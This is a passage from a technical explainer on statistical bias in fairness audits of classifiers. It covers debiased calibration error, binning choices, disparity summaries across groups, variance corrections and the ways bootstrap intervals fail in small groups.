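The divisor is n_b − 1 because ȳ_b(1 − ȳ_b)/n_b is slightly too small on average. In the minority group's last bin, the squared gap is 0.02² = 0.0004 and the correction is 0.35 × 0.65/39 = 0.0058, which leaves −0.0054. Over all five bins, the uncorrected squared error averages 0.0006 and the debiased one −0.0013. A true squared error can't be negative, but an estimate that is correct on average must fall below zero in some samples when the true value is zero or close to it. The negative average here means that the gaps are smaller than chance would usually make them.

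The bin with no returns has an observed frequency of zero, so its estimated variance is also zero and the formula subtracts nothing for that bin. The missing correction averages out over repeated samples, because other samples produce corrections that are too large, but it makes the estimate from one small group less reliable.

Kumar and colleagues also proved how many cases the two estimators need to get within 50% of the true squared error E², for a model with B distinct outputs that are all reasonably common. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the uncorrected estimator needs B/E² cases and the debiased one needs √B/E². With n cases, each bin adds a bias of about 1/n to the uncorrected estimate, for a total of about B/n. The errors that remain after debiasing are positive in some bins and negative in others, so they partly cancel. Going from 15 bins to 60 roughly quadruples the cases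 needed without the correction and doubles them with it. The theorem doesn't specify the constants, so an auditor can't use it to determine whether 200 patients are enough.

Anyone programming the correction should check how it calculates the variance. Kumar and colleagues use the observed frequency, but *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) prints the formula with the average score instead. The two versions agree when the bin is calibrated. In a bin with an average score of 50% and an observed frequency of 10%, the version that uses the average score subtracts nearly three times as much as it should, which hides some of the calibration error the audit is meant to measure.

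### Choosing the bins

Roelofs and colleagues tested how the choice of bins affects estimates of calibration error. They fitted smooth curves to the scores and calibration of ten image classifiers, then simulated 1,000 test sets from each fit, so they knew the true error. Equal-mass bins gave less biased estimates than equal-width bins for every binned estimator they tried. Most of these classifiers' scores were close to 1, so equal-width bins put nearly all cases in the top bin and left the others almost empty.

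They also proposed the monotonic sweep, a way to choose the number of bins. It starts with two equal-mass bins and adds one at a time as long as the observed frequency rises from each bin to the next. When a bin has a lower frequency than the one before it, the sweep stops and uses the previous number of bins. The idea is that a sensible model's true risk rises with its score, so a fall is probably noise. If the risk really does fall somewhere in one group, the sweep will stop early and may hide the fall.

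On the simulated classifiers, the sweep's average bias was about a third smaller than the debiased estimator's with equal-mass bins. For perfectly calibrated models, the sweep was the more biased of the two. It still takes absolute values or squares of the gaps without any correction, so its average estimate is above zero even when the true error is zero.

Petersen and colleagues combined the two methods. Their measure uses the largest number of bins that keeps the frequencies rising steadily with at least ten cases in each bin, then subtracts the sampling variance and takes the square root. They tested it on evenly spread scores, with the true risk equal either to the score or to its square; the squared case has a true root-mean-square error of about 18 points. They repeated each experiment 100 times at several sample sizes. ECE with 15 bins was badly biased in small, well-calibrated samples.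 Debiasing and the bin search each reduced the bias, and the combination did better than either alone. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) have since built the measure into *meval*, a public toolbox for medical imaging, and they consider ECE ill-suited to comparing subgroups.

The ten-case minimum allows up to 20 bins in a group of 200 but only three in a group of 30. Three wide bins can hide a good deal of error, so a very small group may look better calibrated than it is when an auditor compares it with a large one.

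Tied scores cause a separate problem in equal-mass bins. Some recalibration methods give many people the same score, and a bin boundary may then split a tie. If the software leaves tied cases in the order of the data file, and the file lists positive cases before negative ones, neighbouring bins will appear to have very different frequencies of positive cases. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026), which audits detectors of faked media, reported significant calibration gaps between subgroups in a preliminary version. After errors in the treatment of ties were corrected, every subgroup's measured error fell by a factor of two to four, and the confidence intervals for all the gaps included zero.

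### Why a square root or a cut-off brings bias back

Auditors usually want an error in percentage points, which means taking the square root of the debiased squared error. A negative estimate has no real root, so they first replace it with zero. If the true error is zero, the estimates fall on both sides of zero, and replacing the negative ones with zero makes the average too high.

By the same kind of approximation as before, a perfectly calibrated model with evenly spread scores and 15 bins has an average uncorrected root-mean-square error of about 11 points in a group of 200 and 1.6 points in a group of 9,800. With debiasing, the cut-off and the square root, these averages fall to about 3 and 0.4 points. The bias falls by roughly three-quarters in both groups, so the smaller group's error still looks about seven times as large.

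When a model is clearly miscalibrated, the cut-off rarely applies, and the square root makes the estimate slightly too low on average. An auditor can avoid both effects by comparing the estimates of squared error, including negative ones, and converting to percentage points only for display.

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) proved in *V-ECE* that absolute calibration error has no unbiased estimator, even in the simplest setting. A single bin shows why this is plausible. The expected value of any estimate computed from the count of positive cases is a polynomial in the true risk p, and polynomials are smooth. The absolute gap |p − s| between the true risk and the score s has a sharp corner at p = s, so no polynomial can match it everywhere.

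This bias can be partly corrected. Kumar and colleagues suggest simulating new bin frequencies around the observed ones, measuring how far the simulated ECEs exceed the observed ECE on average, and subtracting that excess from the observed ECE. Sadatsafavi and colleagues explain why this "plug-in" approach removes too little where the bias is worst. It treats the observed gap as the true one, but the observed gap is already inflated, and taking the absolute value adds less bias when the gap is larger.

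Sadatsafavi and colleagues propose an alternative, called inversion, which finds the true gap that would produce the observed one on average. Suppose the observed gap is 3 points with a standard error of 3 points. The plug-in correction reduces it to 2.5 points, and inversion reduces it to about 2.2. A true gap of zero would produce an observed gap of 0.80 standard errors on average, so inversion sets any observed gap smaller than that to zero. The method can be applied point by point or with one scaling factor for the entire range of scores. In their simulations, the single factor removed the most bias, but it could slightly increase the typical error of the estimate when there was little bias to remove. Neither version can return a gap below zero, so some bias remains when the model is perfectly calibrated.

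### Measures that avoid folding

Folding happens because the same test cases determine both the size of a gap and its direction. Berta and colleagues use separate cases for each. They divide the test cases into five parts and use four of them to fit a recalibration curve, which estimates the true risk at each score. For each case in the remaining part, they check whether the curve lies above or below the score. If it lies above, they record the outcome minus the score, and if it lies below, they record the score minus the outcome. They repeat this for each part in turn and average all the recorded values to estimate the absolute calibration error.

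If the curve has the right direction everywhere, this average is correct in expectation. If the direction is wrong somewhere, the records there contribute negative values on average and lower the estimate. For a perfectly calibrated model, the expected value is zero at any sample size if the auditor keeps negative results, though Berta and colleagues themselves set them to zero.

One study compared 17 estimators of calibration error on the scores of 176 real classifiers, using simulated outcomes so the true error was known. For absolute error, most estimators that fit and measured on the same cases were too high in 69% to 98% of trials. The versions that used separate data for fitting and measuring were too high in 13% to 34%. The recommended version's estimate was typically 84% of the true absolute error but only 37% of the true squared error.

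These results don't settle which estimator is best for small groups, because the smallest test set in the benchmark had 915 cases. With fewer cases, the recalibration curve has the wrong direction more often, which makes this method more likely to understate real miscalibration. It therefore tends to miss real problems in small groups, whereas ECE tends to cause false alarms about them.

Chatterjee and Barber's rankECE estimates squared calibration error without bins or a fitted curve. It sorts the cases by score, multiplies each case's error (outcome minus score) by the error of the next case, adds up the products and divides by n. In a calibrated model, neighbouring errors are independent and average zero, so their products also average zero. If the model underestimates or overestimates risk over some range of scores, neighbouring errors there tend to have the same sign, so their products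 tend to be positive. The estimate's expected value never exceeds the true squared calibration error, and is only slightly below it unless the calibration curve fluctuates wildly.

The drawback of rankECE is its higher variance. For a perfectly calibrated model with evenly spread scores, its standard error is about 0.18/√n, or 0.013 in a group of 200. The debiased squared error with 15 bins has a standard error of about 0.005 in the same group. A test at the 5% level would therefore begin to detect miscalibration at a root-mean-square error of about 15 points with rankECE and about 9 points with the binned estimate, provided the bins don't hide the miscalibration. Roelofs and colleagues report similar limits for ECE and their sweep estimator. With fewer than 500 cases, miscalibration had to exceed 10 points for reliable detection, and detecting 2 points took more than 10,000 cases.

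The Brier-based measure that held steady in the skin-lesion study is simpler. Ricci Lara and colleagues used the validation set to fit Platt scaling, a logistic curve that converts scores into better-calibrated ones. They then calculated the Brier score on the test set before and after the conversion. The difference is the calibration loss, the part of the Brier score that recalibration removes. Because the curve is fixed before testing, the calibration loss is an ordinary average over test cases, and its expected value doesn't depend on their number.

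In a fairness audit, this calibration loss can miss miscalibration in a small group. Ricci Lara and colleagues fitted a single curve to patients of all skin tones, so light-skinned patients largely determined its shape. If a model were well calibrated for them but overestimated risk for dark-skinned patients, the curve would change very little and the calibration loss would be close to zero in both groups. Measuring a group's miscalibration requires a curve fitted to that group, which will be imprecise if the group is small.

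### Intercept, slope and calibration curves

The simplest way to avoid folding is to keep the sign, by subtracting the average score from the observed frequency in the whole group. This difference is unbiased at any sample size. In the hospital example it is zero for the minority group, with a standard error of about 2 points, compared with 0.3 points for the majority group. Unlike ECE, it also shows whether the model overestimates or underestimates risk. The direction matters because if the hospital's model underestimates the minority group's risk, patients who need follow-up care may not get it.

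The calibration intercept expresses the same idea on the scale of log-odds, where logit(r) = ln(r/(1 − r)). The auditor fits

logit P(Y = 1) = a + logit(r)

to the group's test cases. A positive intercept a means that the scores are too low on the whole, and a negative one means that they are too high. Petersen and colleagues suggest it as an additional check for each group.

A model can have an intercept of zero and still overestimate high risks while underestimating low ones. The calibration slope detects this pattern. It is the number b in

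logit P(Y = 1) = a + b × logit(r)

A slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close together. With only 20 returning patients, the slope will be imprecise. Both numbers can also miss a more irregular pattern, such as scores that are accurate at both ends but too high in the middle.

A calibration curve can reveal such patterns. The auditor fits a smooth curve of observed risk against score and compares it with the diagonal, where the two are equal. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) found that curves from standard recalibration methods, such as Platt scaling, were typically closer to the true relationship than binned diagrams were.

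Medical researchers often reduce the calibration curve to one number, the integrated calibration index, which is its average absolute distance from the diagonal. Because the distances are absolute, random deviations above and below the diagonal add up instead of canceling out. Sadatsafavi and colleagues note that if two groups have the same true index, the estimate will tend to be higher in the smaller one. They illustrate the problem with 40,830 heart-attack patients from the GUSTO-I trial, testing one model developed on 8,830 patients and another developed on 500 of those. Their corrections for this bias were largest where the curve was close to the diagonal relative to its standard error, and left the index unchanged where the curve lay far from the diagonal.

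A calibration curve shows whether the model overestimates or underestimates risk, and an uncertainty band around it shows where the group has too few cases to judge. Van Calster and colleagues consider a calibration plot essential when reporting on any medical prediction model, and Petersen and colleagues include one for selected groups alongside their debiased measure. In the hospital example, only 41 minority patients have scores of 0.15 or more. Around a score of 0.33, the band would extend roughly 15 percentage points above and below the curve, so the auditor couldn't tell from the plot whether the model is well calibrated for the patients it flags.

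## Why summaries across many groups exaggerate disparities

The hospital audit compares two groups, but some audits have to compare far more. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, combine six attributes, including gender, ethnic background and nationality, into 2,592 intersectional groups. That is too many results to review one by one, and a developer may have hundreds of candidate models to choose from. Auditors therefore reduce the group results to one number, a disparity summary. This number is usually too high because it includes random differences between groups as well as real ones.

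### The common summaries

Lum and colleagues found five summaries in research papers and software, and added the variance as a sixth. In the table below, Y_k is the observed performance of group k, K is the number of groups, Ȳ is the unweighted average of the K results, and abs means absolute value. The last two columns give approximate averages for a model whose true accuracy is 80% in each of ten groups. This model has no real disparity, so the ratio should be 1 and every other summary should be zero.

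| Summary | Formula | Ten groups of 50 | Ten groups of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest minus smallest | max Y_k − min Y_k | 17 points | 1.7 points |
| Ratio of largest to smallest | max Y_k / min Y_k | 1.25 | 1.02 |
| Largest deviation from the mean | max abs(Y_k − Ȳ) | 10 points | 1.0 point |
| Mean absolute deviation | Σ abs(Y_k − Ȳ) / K | 4.3 points | 0.43 points |
| Variance | Σ (Y_k − Ȳ)² / (K − 1) | 0.0032 | 0.000032 |
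| Generalized entropy index (α = 2) | Σ [(Y_k/Ȳ)² − 1] / 2K | 0.0023 | 0.000023 |

With 50 people in each group, each group's accuracy has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or 5.7 points. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, and the lowest is equally far below it. The gap between them therefore averages 3.08 standard errors, or about 17 points.

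The generalized entropy index comes from research on economic inequality. Its parameter α sets how much weight large deviations get, and at α = 2 the index is roughly half the variance divided by the squared mean.

Microsoft's toolkit Fairlearn reports the highest group result minus the lowest or, on request, the largest difference between any group's result and the result for the whole dataset. It also reports a ratio, with the smaller value divided by the larger. In 2022 Lum and colleagues noted that neither Fairlearn nor LinkedIn's LiFT, which uses the entropy index, measured the uncertainty of these numbers. Fairlearn's developers added bootstrap intervals in *v0.10.0*, released in December 2023 according to the release list in piwheels' *fairlearn*, but the intervals are still off by default. In *Confidence Interval Estimation*, the developers warn that noise matters more when a sample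 is divided into groups, but they don't mention that the largest difference is too high on average. An interval doesn't remove that error, and bootstrapping adds to it.

IBM's toolkit AIF360 computes the entropy index across all combinations of the protected attributes. It gives each person a "benefit" of 1 for a correct prediction, 2 for a false positive and 0 for a false negative, and measures how unequal the groups' average benefits are. Its documented methods don't include standard errors or confidence intervals.

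### Why noise pushes the summaries upward

For the mean absolute deviation, the cause is the same loss of sign that inflates calibration error. Suppose group k's true performance is μ_k and the average over groups is μ̄. The observed deviation Y_k − Ȳ is right on average, but its absolute value is not. Jensen's inequality states that for a convex function, one whose graph never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points, the average of the function is at least the function of the average. The absolute value is convex, so

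E[abs(Y_k − Ȳ)] ≥ abs(E[Y_k − Ȳ]) = abs(μ_k − μ̄)

Averaging over the groups gives the result for the whole summary. Lum and colleagues use a similar argument for the largest deviation from the mean.

The observed gap between the highest and lowest group results is, on average, larger than the true gap. Let A be the group for which the model truly works best and B the group for which it works worst, with observed results Y_A and Y_B. The highest observed result is at least Y_A and the lowest is at most Y_B, so the observed gap is at least Y_A − Y_B, which on average equals the true gap. The observed gap exceeds Y_A − Y_B whenever another group scores above A or below B by chance. This happens most often when the groups' true results are close together, so the exaggeration is greatest for the fairest models.

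The variance has an exact formula. Write σ_k for the standard error of group k's result. The expected value of Y_k² is μ_k² + σ_k², and if the groups' results are independent, the expected value of Ȳ² is μ̄² + Σσ_k²/K². Since Σ(Y_k − Ȳ)² equals ΣY_k² − KȲ², substituting both and dividing by K − 1 gives

expected variance = true variance + (1/K) Σ σ_k²

The second term is the average sampling variance. In the example with ten groups of 50, it is 0.0032, so a perfectly fair model seems to have a standard deviation of 5.7 points between groups. The derivation requires groups that don't overlap. If an auditor includes both women and Black women, Black women are counted in both groups and the formula no longer holds exactly.

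### The false comparison between attributes

Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people, split evenly into 5 to 150 groups. They spaced the groups' true performance evenly between a lower limit and 90%, tried several lower limits, and repeated each setting 1,000 times. All six summaries were too high on average, and the excess grew with the number of groups. When every group's true performance was 90%, the variance formula implies an apparent standard deviation of about 1 point with five groups and about 5 points with 150.

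This can mislead an auditor who compares disparities across attributes. Lum and colleagues imagine a spam filter that developers check across 15 age bands and 40 languages. If the filter is 90% accurate for everyone and the 5,000 people are split evenly among the groups, the largest gap in measured accuracy will average about 6 points between age bands and about 12 points between languages. The auditor would wrongly conclude that the filter treats speakers of different languages less equally than people of different ages.

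Lum and colleagues add that the steady rise in bias with the number of groups results from dividing people evenly. An attribute with fewer categories can have the larger bias if some of those categories are tiny. Suppose one attribute divides 5,000 people into ten groups of 500, and another divides them into one group of 4,900 and four groups of 25. If accuracy is the same in every group, the average sampling variance is 16 times as large for the second attribute, even though it has half as many groups.

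An exaggerated disparity can also lead developers to make a model worse. Lum and colleagues warn that developers may retrain a model to remove a gap that is mostly noise, and so make it less accurate for every group. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes the same danger in automatic training methods, which penalise observed gaps without checking whether noise could explain them.

### Subtracting the sampling variance

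The auditor can correct the variance in the same way as the squared calibration error, by subtracting the estimated sampling variance:

corrected variance = Σ (Y_k − Ȳ)²/(K − 1) − (1/K) Σ σ̂_k²

Here σ̂_k is the estimated standard error for group k. William Cochran introduced this estimator in 1954, in work on combining the results of different experiments, and Larry Hedges and Ingram Olkin popularised it in 1985 for meta-analysis, which faces a nearly identical problem. Twenty trials of a drug will report different effects even if the true effect is the same in all of them, so researchers subtract the variation that sampling error explains and see how much is left.

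Suppose a model classifies 44, 43, 42, 41, 41, 40, 39, 38, 37 and 35 people correctly in ten groups of 50. Accuracy ranges from 70% to 88%, a gap of 18 points. The variance between groups is 0.00311, and the average sampling variance is 0.00314. Subtracting the second from the first gives a corrected variance just below zero, so these results vary about as much as those of a model that is equally accurate for every group would.

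In simulations with 100 groups, Lum and colleagues found that the corrected estimates were centred on the true variance, whether the groups all had 50 members or ranged from 10 to 90. The correction mattered most when the groups' true performance did not differ. When true performance ranged from 10% to 90%, the true variance was 0.055, and sampling noise in groups of 50 adds only about 7% to that.

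Lum and colleagues follow the usual convention of replacing negative estimates with zero. This brings back some of the bias, as it does for calibration error. For a fair model with ten groups of 50, the average estimate after this replacement is a little under a fifth of the average uncorrected estimate.

The correction also depends on accurate standard errors. Lum and colleagues estimate the sampling variance as Y_k(1 − Y_k)/n_k, which is always zero for a group of one, even though the true sampling variance is largest at that size. Dividing by n_k − 1 instead, as in the debiased calibration error, removes the error in larger groups but is impossible for a group of one. The method therefore cannot handle data like the Adult income dataset, which has many one-person groups, unless the auditor merges some categories.

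Even an accurate variance doesn't show which groups are worse off, so an auditor still needs each group's result and its interval. Suppose the model is 80% accurate for nine groups and 60% accurate for the tenth. The variance is 0.004, the same as if the model were 74% accurate for five groups and 86% accurate for the other five. A serious problem for one group therefore gives the same variance as a moderate problem for half of them. Because the deviations are squared, a group with accuracy far above the mean also raises the variance as much as one equally far below it.

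*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes a summary based on those intervals. For each group, the auditor calculates a confidence interval for the performance gap between its members and everyone else. If the interval includes zero, the group counts as zero. Otherwise, it counts as the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval. The auditor then averages these values over all groups.

This "significant excess" removes nearly all the false disparity, but it also discards a lot of real disparity. Suppose two groups each have a true gap of 20 points, and the auditor uses 95% intervals. The larger group, with a standard error of 1 point, contributes about 18 points on average, while the smaller group, with a standard error of 10 points, contributes only about 4. A score of zero means that the auditor has not demonstrated a disparity, which in small groups is weak evidence that there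 is none.

### Leaving small groups out, or giving them less weight

Some auditors drop groups below a minimum size. This reduces the noise, but Lum and colleagues object that it may further marginalise people who are already marginalised, since the audit no longer covers them. It may not reduce the noise enough, either. A minimum of 50 people would keep every group in the example where chance alone produces a 17-point gap. *Intersecting Groups*, from the developers of the Fairlearn toolkit, recommends reporting the number of people next to each result, which at least lets readers see which results are fragile.

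*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) keeps the small groups but gives their gaps less weight. It aims to protect intersectional groups because a model can look fair on each attribute separately and still be very unfair. For example, if the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, a model that selects all Black men and white women, but no Black women or white men, selects half of each race and half of each sex.

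Their definition multiplies each group's gap by its share of the population. A model is fair at tolerance γ if, for every group g,

P(g) × abs(overall selection rate − selection rate in g) ≤ γ

For false positive rates, P(g) becomes the share of the population that belongs to the group and doesn't have the outcome. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that this lets an auditor ignore very small groups, and argue that statistical estimation requires this.

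Weighting a group's selection rate by the group's share of the test set limits its standard error, however small the group. If n_g of the n people in the test set belong to the group and its selection rate is p, the weighted standard error is √(p(1 − p)n_g)/n, which can't exceed 0.5/√n. With 5,000 people, that limit is 0.7 percentage points. Kearns and colleagues proved a more general bound that covers all the groups at once, as long as the rules that define them are not too complex.

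However, weighting gaps by group size can hide a severe disparity. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, consider a model that selects 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. If the minority is half the population, its weighted gap is 17.5 points. At a tenth of the population the gap is 6.3 points, and at a hundredth it is 0.7, although minority members fare just as badly in all three cases. Foulds and colleagues accept the statistical purpose of this weighted definition and note that someone who cares only about total welfare could defend it on ethical grounds, but they argue that it fails to protect minorities.

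Himmelreich and colleagues add that, with a tolerance of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has essentially no protection, because a model that is wrong about every member and right about everyone else would pass. They also argue that the definition discourages data collection. If accuracy is 15% in a group and 85% overall, the weighted gap is 0.007 when the group supplies 1% of the data and 0.14 when it supplies 20% (the paper misprints the second figure as 0.014). An auditor who recruits more people from the group could therefore turn a pass into a failure without any change in the model. Using the group's share of the real population instead of the sample would fix this second problem but not the first.

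Small groups can also make up most of a population. Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, describe a population of 991 groups, one with 1% of the people and the other 990 with 0.1% each. With a tolerance of 0.001, a model could not fail the weighted definition because of how it treated those 990 groups, which together contain 99% of the population. Molina and Loiseau prefer to control directly how many people belong to groups with a disparity above a stated size.

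Foulds and colleagues propose differential fairness, which ignores group size. For every pair of groups and every decision, the ratio of the two groups' rates must lie between e^−ε and e^ε, where a smaller ε is fairer. In their example, ε is ln 8, or about 2.1, whatever the minority's share. But as *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) points out, this measure depends only on the best and worst groups, so it shares the weakness of other summaries based on extremes. A model that selects people at a true rate of 80% in each of ten groups of 50 would typically have a measured ε of about 0.9, as if it rejected one group two and a half times as often as another.

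Weighting groups by size is a defensible way to measure how much a disparity affects the whole population. But it is a poor way to deal with noise, because having few test cases makes a group's gap uncertain without making it less harmful. Himmelreich and colleagues suggest asking instead whether the model is good enough for every group. In the stricter of their two versions, the auditor calculates a lower confidence limit for each group's accuracy and reports the lowest. For the ten groups above, the lowest limit is 59%, from the group with 35 correct predictions out of 50. It is low partly because there are so few test cases, and testing more people from the group would tend to raise the limit.

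## Bootstrap intervals and where they fail

Rates and AUROC have formulas for their uncertainty, but many other metrics, such as debiased calibration error and calibration curves, have no simple formula. For these, auditors usually use the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the test cases many times.

### The procedure

For one group and one metric, the most common version works as follows:

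1. Take the group's n test cases, each with its score and outcome.
2. Draw n cases from them at random, with replacement. Some cases will appear several times, and about 37% won't appear at all.
3. Compute the metric on this resample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Sort the results and read off the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, which are the ends of the 95% interval.

The auditor can't draw more test sets from the population, so they resample from the test set instead. If the test set is similar to the population, the resampled results vary around the observed result about as much as results from new test sets would vary around the true value. For a gap between two groups, the auditor resamples each group separately and subtracts one group's result from the other's.

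Petersen and colleagues drew 200 resamples per group and used the median along with the interval. Only about five of 200 results lie below the lower limit, so repeating the resampling would typically move each limit by about a fifth of a standard error. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), an audit of fairness corrections for vendors' early-warning systems, used 5,000 resamples, which reduces that movement to about a twenty-fifth of a standard error. More resamples reduce this simulation noise but add no information about a small group.

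The bootstrap works acceptably for a moderate rate and about 20 cases. In the hospital example, the model found 14 of the 20 minority patients who returned. If every resample contains 20 returning patients, the true positive rate has a bootstrap interval of 50% to 90% and a Wilson interval of 48% to 85%. The smallest gender category in *Fairness Theatre* had 42 people and a true positive rate of 67%, or 12 of 18. Its bootstrap interval was 44% to 88%, and the Wilson interval would be 44% to 84%.

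A resample can also miss one of the outcomes. If two of 20 patients returned, 12% of resamples include neither, and AUROC is undefined in those. The toolbox by Sutariya and Petersen avoids this by resampling positive and negative cases separately when there are few of them. It can bootstrap any metric, but it also has Wilson intervals for rates and formula-based intervals for AUROC. In groups of 50 or fewer it switches to a different AUROC formula, because the usual one has very poor coverage there.

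### Resample people, not records

Like the formulas for rates, the bootstrap treats the test cases as independent, but medical test sets often contain several images or visits per patient.

Suppose each patient has five visits, and the correlation between the results of any two visits by the same patient is 0.5. The variance of a rate is then 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times what it would be for the same number of unrelated visits. An auditor who resamples individual visits will miss this correlation and get an interval that is too narrow by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. Drawing patients with replacement and including all the visits of each patient drawn corrects this. Sutariya and Petersen used a simpler method in a study of chest X-rays, keeping only one image per patient.

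### Intervals that collapse in tiny groups

If a model is right about all five members of a group, every bootstrap resample has an accuracy of 100%, so the bootstrap interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 48% to 100%. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, call such single-point intervals misleading because they hide how the result might differ in other samples.

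Both answers appear in the tables of a real audit, *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022), which examined two models that predict whether a patient will die within about a year. Doctors at Stanford wanted to use the models to choose patients for advance care planning, a conversation about the care a patient wants near the end of life. Waiting to see which patients died would have taken too long, so the researchers asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if the patient died within one or two years, and counted "no" as a positive case.

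They used Clopper-Pearson intervals for the share of positive cases in each group and 1,000 bootstrap resamples for the models' performance. Five out of five therefore has a Clopper-Pearson interval of 48% to 100% in one column and a bootstrap interval of 100% to 100% in another. The table below compares some of their bootstrap intervals with Clopper-Pearson intervals for the same counts.

| Group and metric | Count | Bootstrap interval | Clopper-Pearson interval |
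|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific Islander women, hospital medicine: share of negative cases not flagged | 5 of 5 | 100% to 100% | 48% to 100% |
| Ages 51 to 60, hospital medicine: true positive rate | 0 of 11 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% |
| Hispanic men with race "Other", cancer ward: true positive rate | 0 of 13 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 25% |
| Ages 61 to 70, primary care: true positive rate | 1 of 10 | −13% to 20% | 0.3% to 45% |

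The impossible −13% comes from the version of the bootstrap they chose, which takes the distances from the observed rate to the two ends of the resampled range and swaps them. For 1 of 10, the resampled rates ran from 0% to about 33%, or from 10 points below the observed rate to 23 points above it. Swapping those distances gives an interval from 23 points below the observed rate to 10 points above it, or about −13% to 20%.

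These collapsed intervals affected the audit's findings. Lu and colleagues called a difference significant when a group's interval didn't overlap the interval for all patients, and they treated results based on fewer than ten patients as inconclusive. The group aged 51 to 60 had 11 positive patients, enough to pass that minimum, and the model found none of them. It found 26 of all 133 positive patients in hospital medicine, with an interval of 12% to 26%, so the audit reported a significantly lower rate for this age group. But if those 26 were scattered at random among the 133, a group of 11 would contain none of them about 8% of the time.

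The evidence for the 13 Hispanic men is stronger. The model found 28 of the 105 positive patients on the cancer ward, and 13 of those patients chosen at random would include none of the 28 only about 1% of the time. The audit compared many groups, so this evidence is weaker than the 1% suggests. Still, the two results differ a good deal in strength, yet the bootstrap gave both an interval of 0% to 0%.

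Lu and colleagues recommend printing the numerator and denominator next to every metric, as they did, so that readers can see when an extreme value comes from a handful of patients. They say they would use exact intervals such as Clopper-Pearson for small groups in future. They attribute the zero-width bootstrap intervals to groups with a single data point, but the width is also zero in any group where every case has the same result. Some patients also appear more than once in their hospital data, and the bootstrap they describe doesn't group records by patient.

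For a simple rate, the bootstrap has much the same faults as the textbook interval. The resampled rates have the same variance that the textbook formula uses, p̂(1 − p̂)/n, where p̂ is the observed rate. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) reports that the two intervals nearly coincide in moderate and large groups, and that in small groups the bootstrap interval is also often off-centre and too narrow. If a model's true positive rate is 95% and a group has 20 positive cases, the model will find all 20 in 36% of test sets. The bootstrap interval is then 100% to 100% and misses the true value, so in this example a nominal 95% interval covers the true rate in at most 64% of test sets.

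No single minimum test-set size makes bootstrap intervals reliable. André and colleagues tested several kinds of interval on 24 medical imaging tasks and found that reliable intervals needed from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the metric and other features of the study.

### A second layer of noise

If a metric is biased upwards in small samples, resampling tends to add to the bias. In *Robustness of Fairness*, Kamp, Zhao and Kutty resampled two held-out datasets 800 times each, one of 1,150 COMPAS defendants and one of 400 German loan applicants. They kept their models fixed and recorded accuracy and the absolute gap in true positive rates between two groups. On COMPAS, the standard deviation was about 1.5 points for accuracy and 4.5 points for the gap.

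They also adjusted the models to equalise the groups' true positive rates, either alone or together with their false positive rates. The average absolute gap on COMPAS fell to between 3.4 and 4.8 points, and its standard deviation to between 2.5 and 3.3. Taking absolute values could produce figures like these even if no disparity remained and the gap varied as much as before. If the gap in the held-out data were exactly zero and the resampled gaps still had a standard deviation of 4.5 points, their absolute values would average 3.6 points, with a standard deviation of 2.7.

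Lum and colleagues worked out how resampling affects the variance between groups, the disparity summary they recommend. Let μ be a group's true rate, Y its observed rate in n test cases and Y* its rate in a resample. The variance of Y* has two parts:

Var(Y*) = E[Y(1 − Y)/n] + Var(Y)

The first part is the noise that resampling adds. The second is the noise already in the test set, μ(1 − μ)/n. Since Y(1 − Y) averages μ(1 − μ)(1 − 1/n), the sum is

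Var(Y*) = (2 − 1/n) × μ(1 − μ)/n

A resampled rate therefore has almost twice the sampling variance of an observed one. The usual correction subtracts the sampling variance once, which is enough for the original test set but not for a resample. The double-corrected estimator subtracts both layers from each resample:

Σ (Y*_k − Ȳ*)²/(K − 1) − (1/K) Σ (2 − 1/n_k) Y*_k(1 − Y*_k)/n_k

In the earlier example of ten groups of 50, the variance between groups and the average sampling variance were both about 0.0031, so the corrected variance was about zero. In resamples of these data, the uncorrected variance averages about 0.0062, because resampling adds sampling noise to the noise already in the data. Subtracting the sampling variance once leaves about 0.0031, the amount the correction was supposed to remove, so it must be subtracted twice to bring the average close to zero.

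Lum and colleagues tested all three versions in their simulations with 100 groups. True performance was either 80% in every group or spread evenly from 10% to 90% across the groups. The table shows how many of 1,000 nominal 95% intervals contained the true variance.

| Group sizes | True performance | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
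| Unequal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal | Unequal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When all groups perform equally well, the true variance is zero. The uncorrected interval can't include zero unless the resampled rates are identical in every group, which almost never happens. The once-corrected interval fails here because it is in the wrong place and averaging over 100 groups makes it narrow. With fewer groups it would be wider and miss zero less often. The double-corrected intervals cover more than 95% in these two rows because they can miss zero only by lying entirely above it, and because resampling overstates the spread when there is no real disparity.

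They then trained a model to predict who earned more than $50,000, using the Adult income dataset, which has records of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. The test set contained 30% of these people. Its smallest racial group, American Indian and Eskimo, had about 130 members, and its smallest age group, 86 to 95, had about 15. A true positive rate includes only people who earned more than $50,000, so some of the rates came from very few people.

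The uncorrected intervals for the variance in true positive rates excluded zero for both race and age, so an auditor would have reported a clear disparity. The double-corrected intervals included zero for both. The uncorrected intervals were not evidence of a disparity, because they would almost certainly have excluded zero even for a perfectly fair model. The corrected intervals don't establish equal treatment either, because they also include variances above zero.

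### Resampling a debiased calibration error

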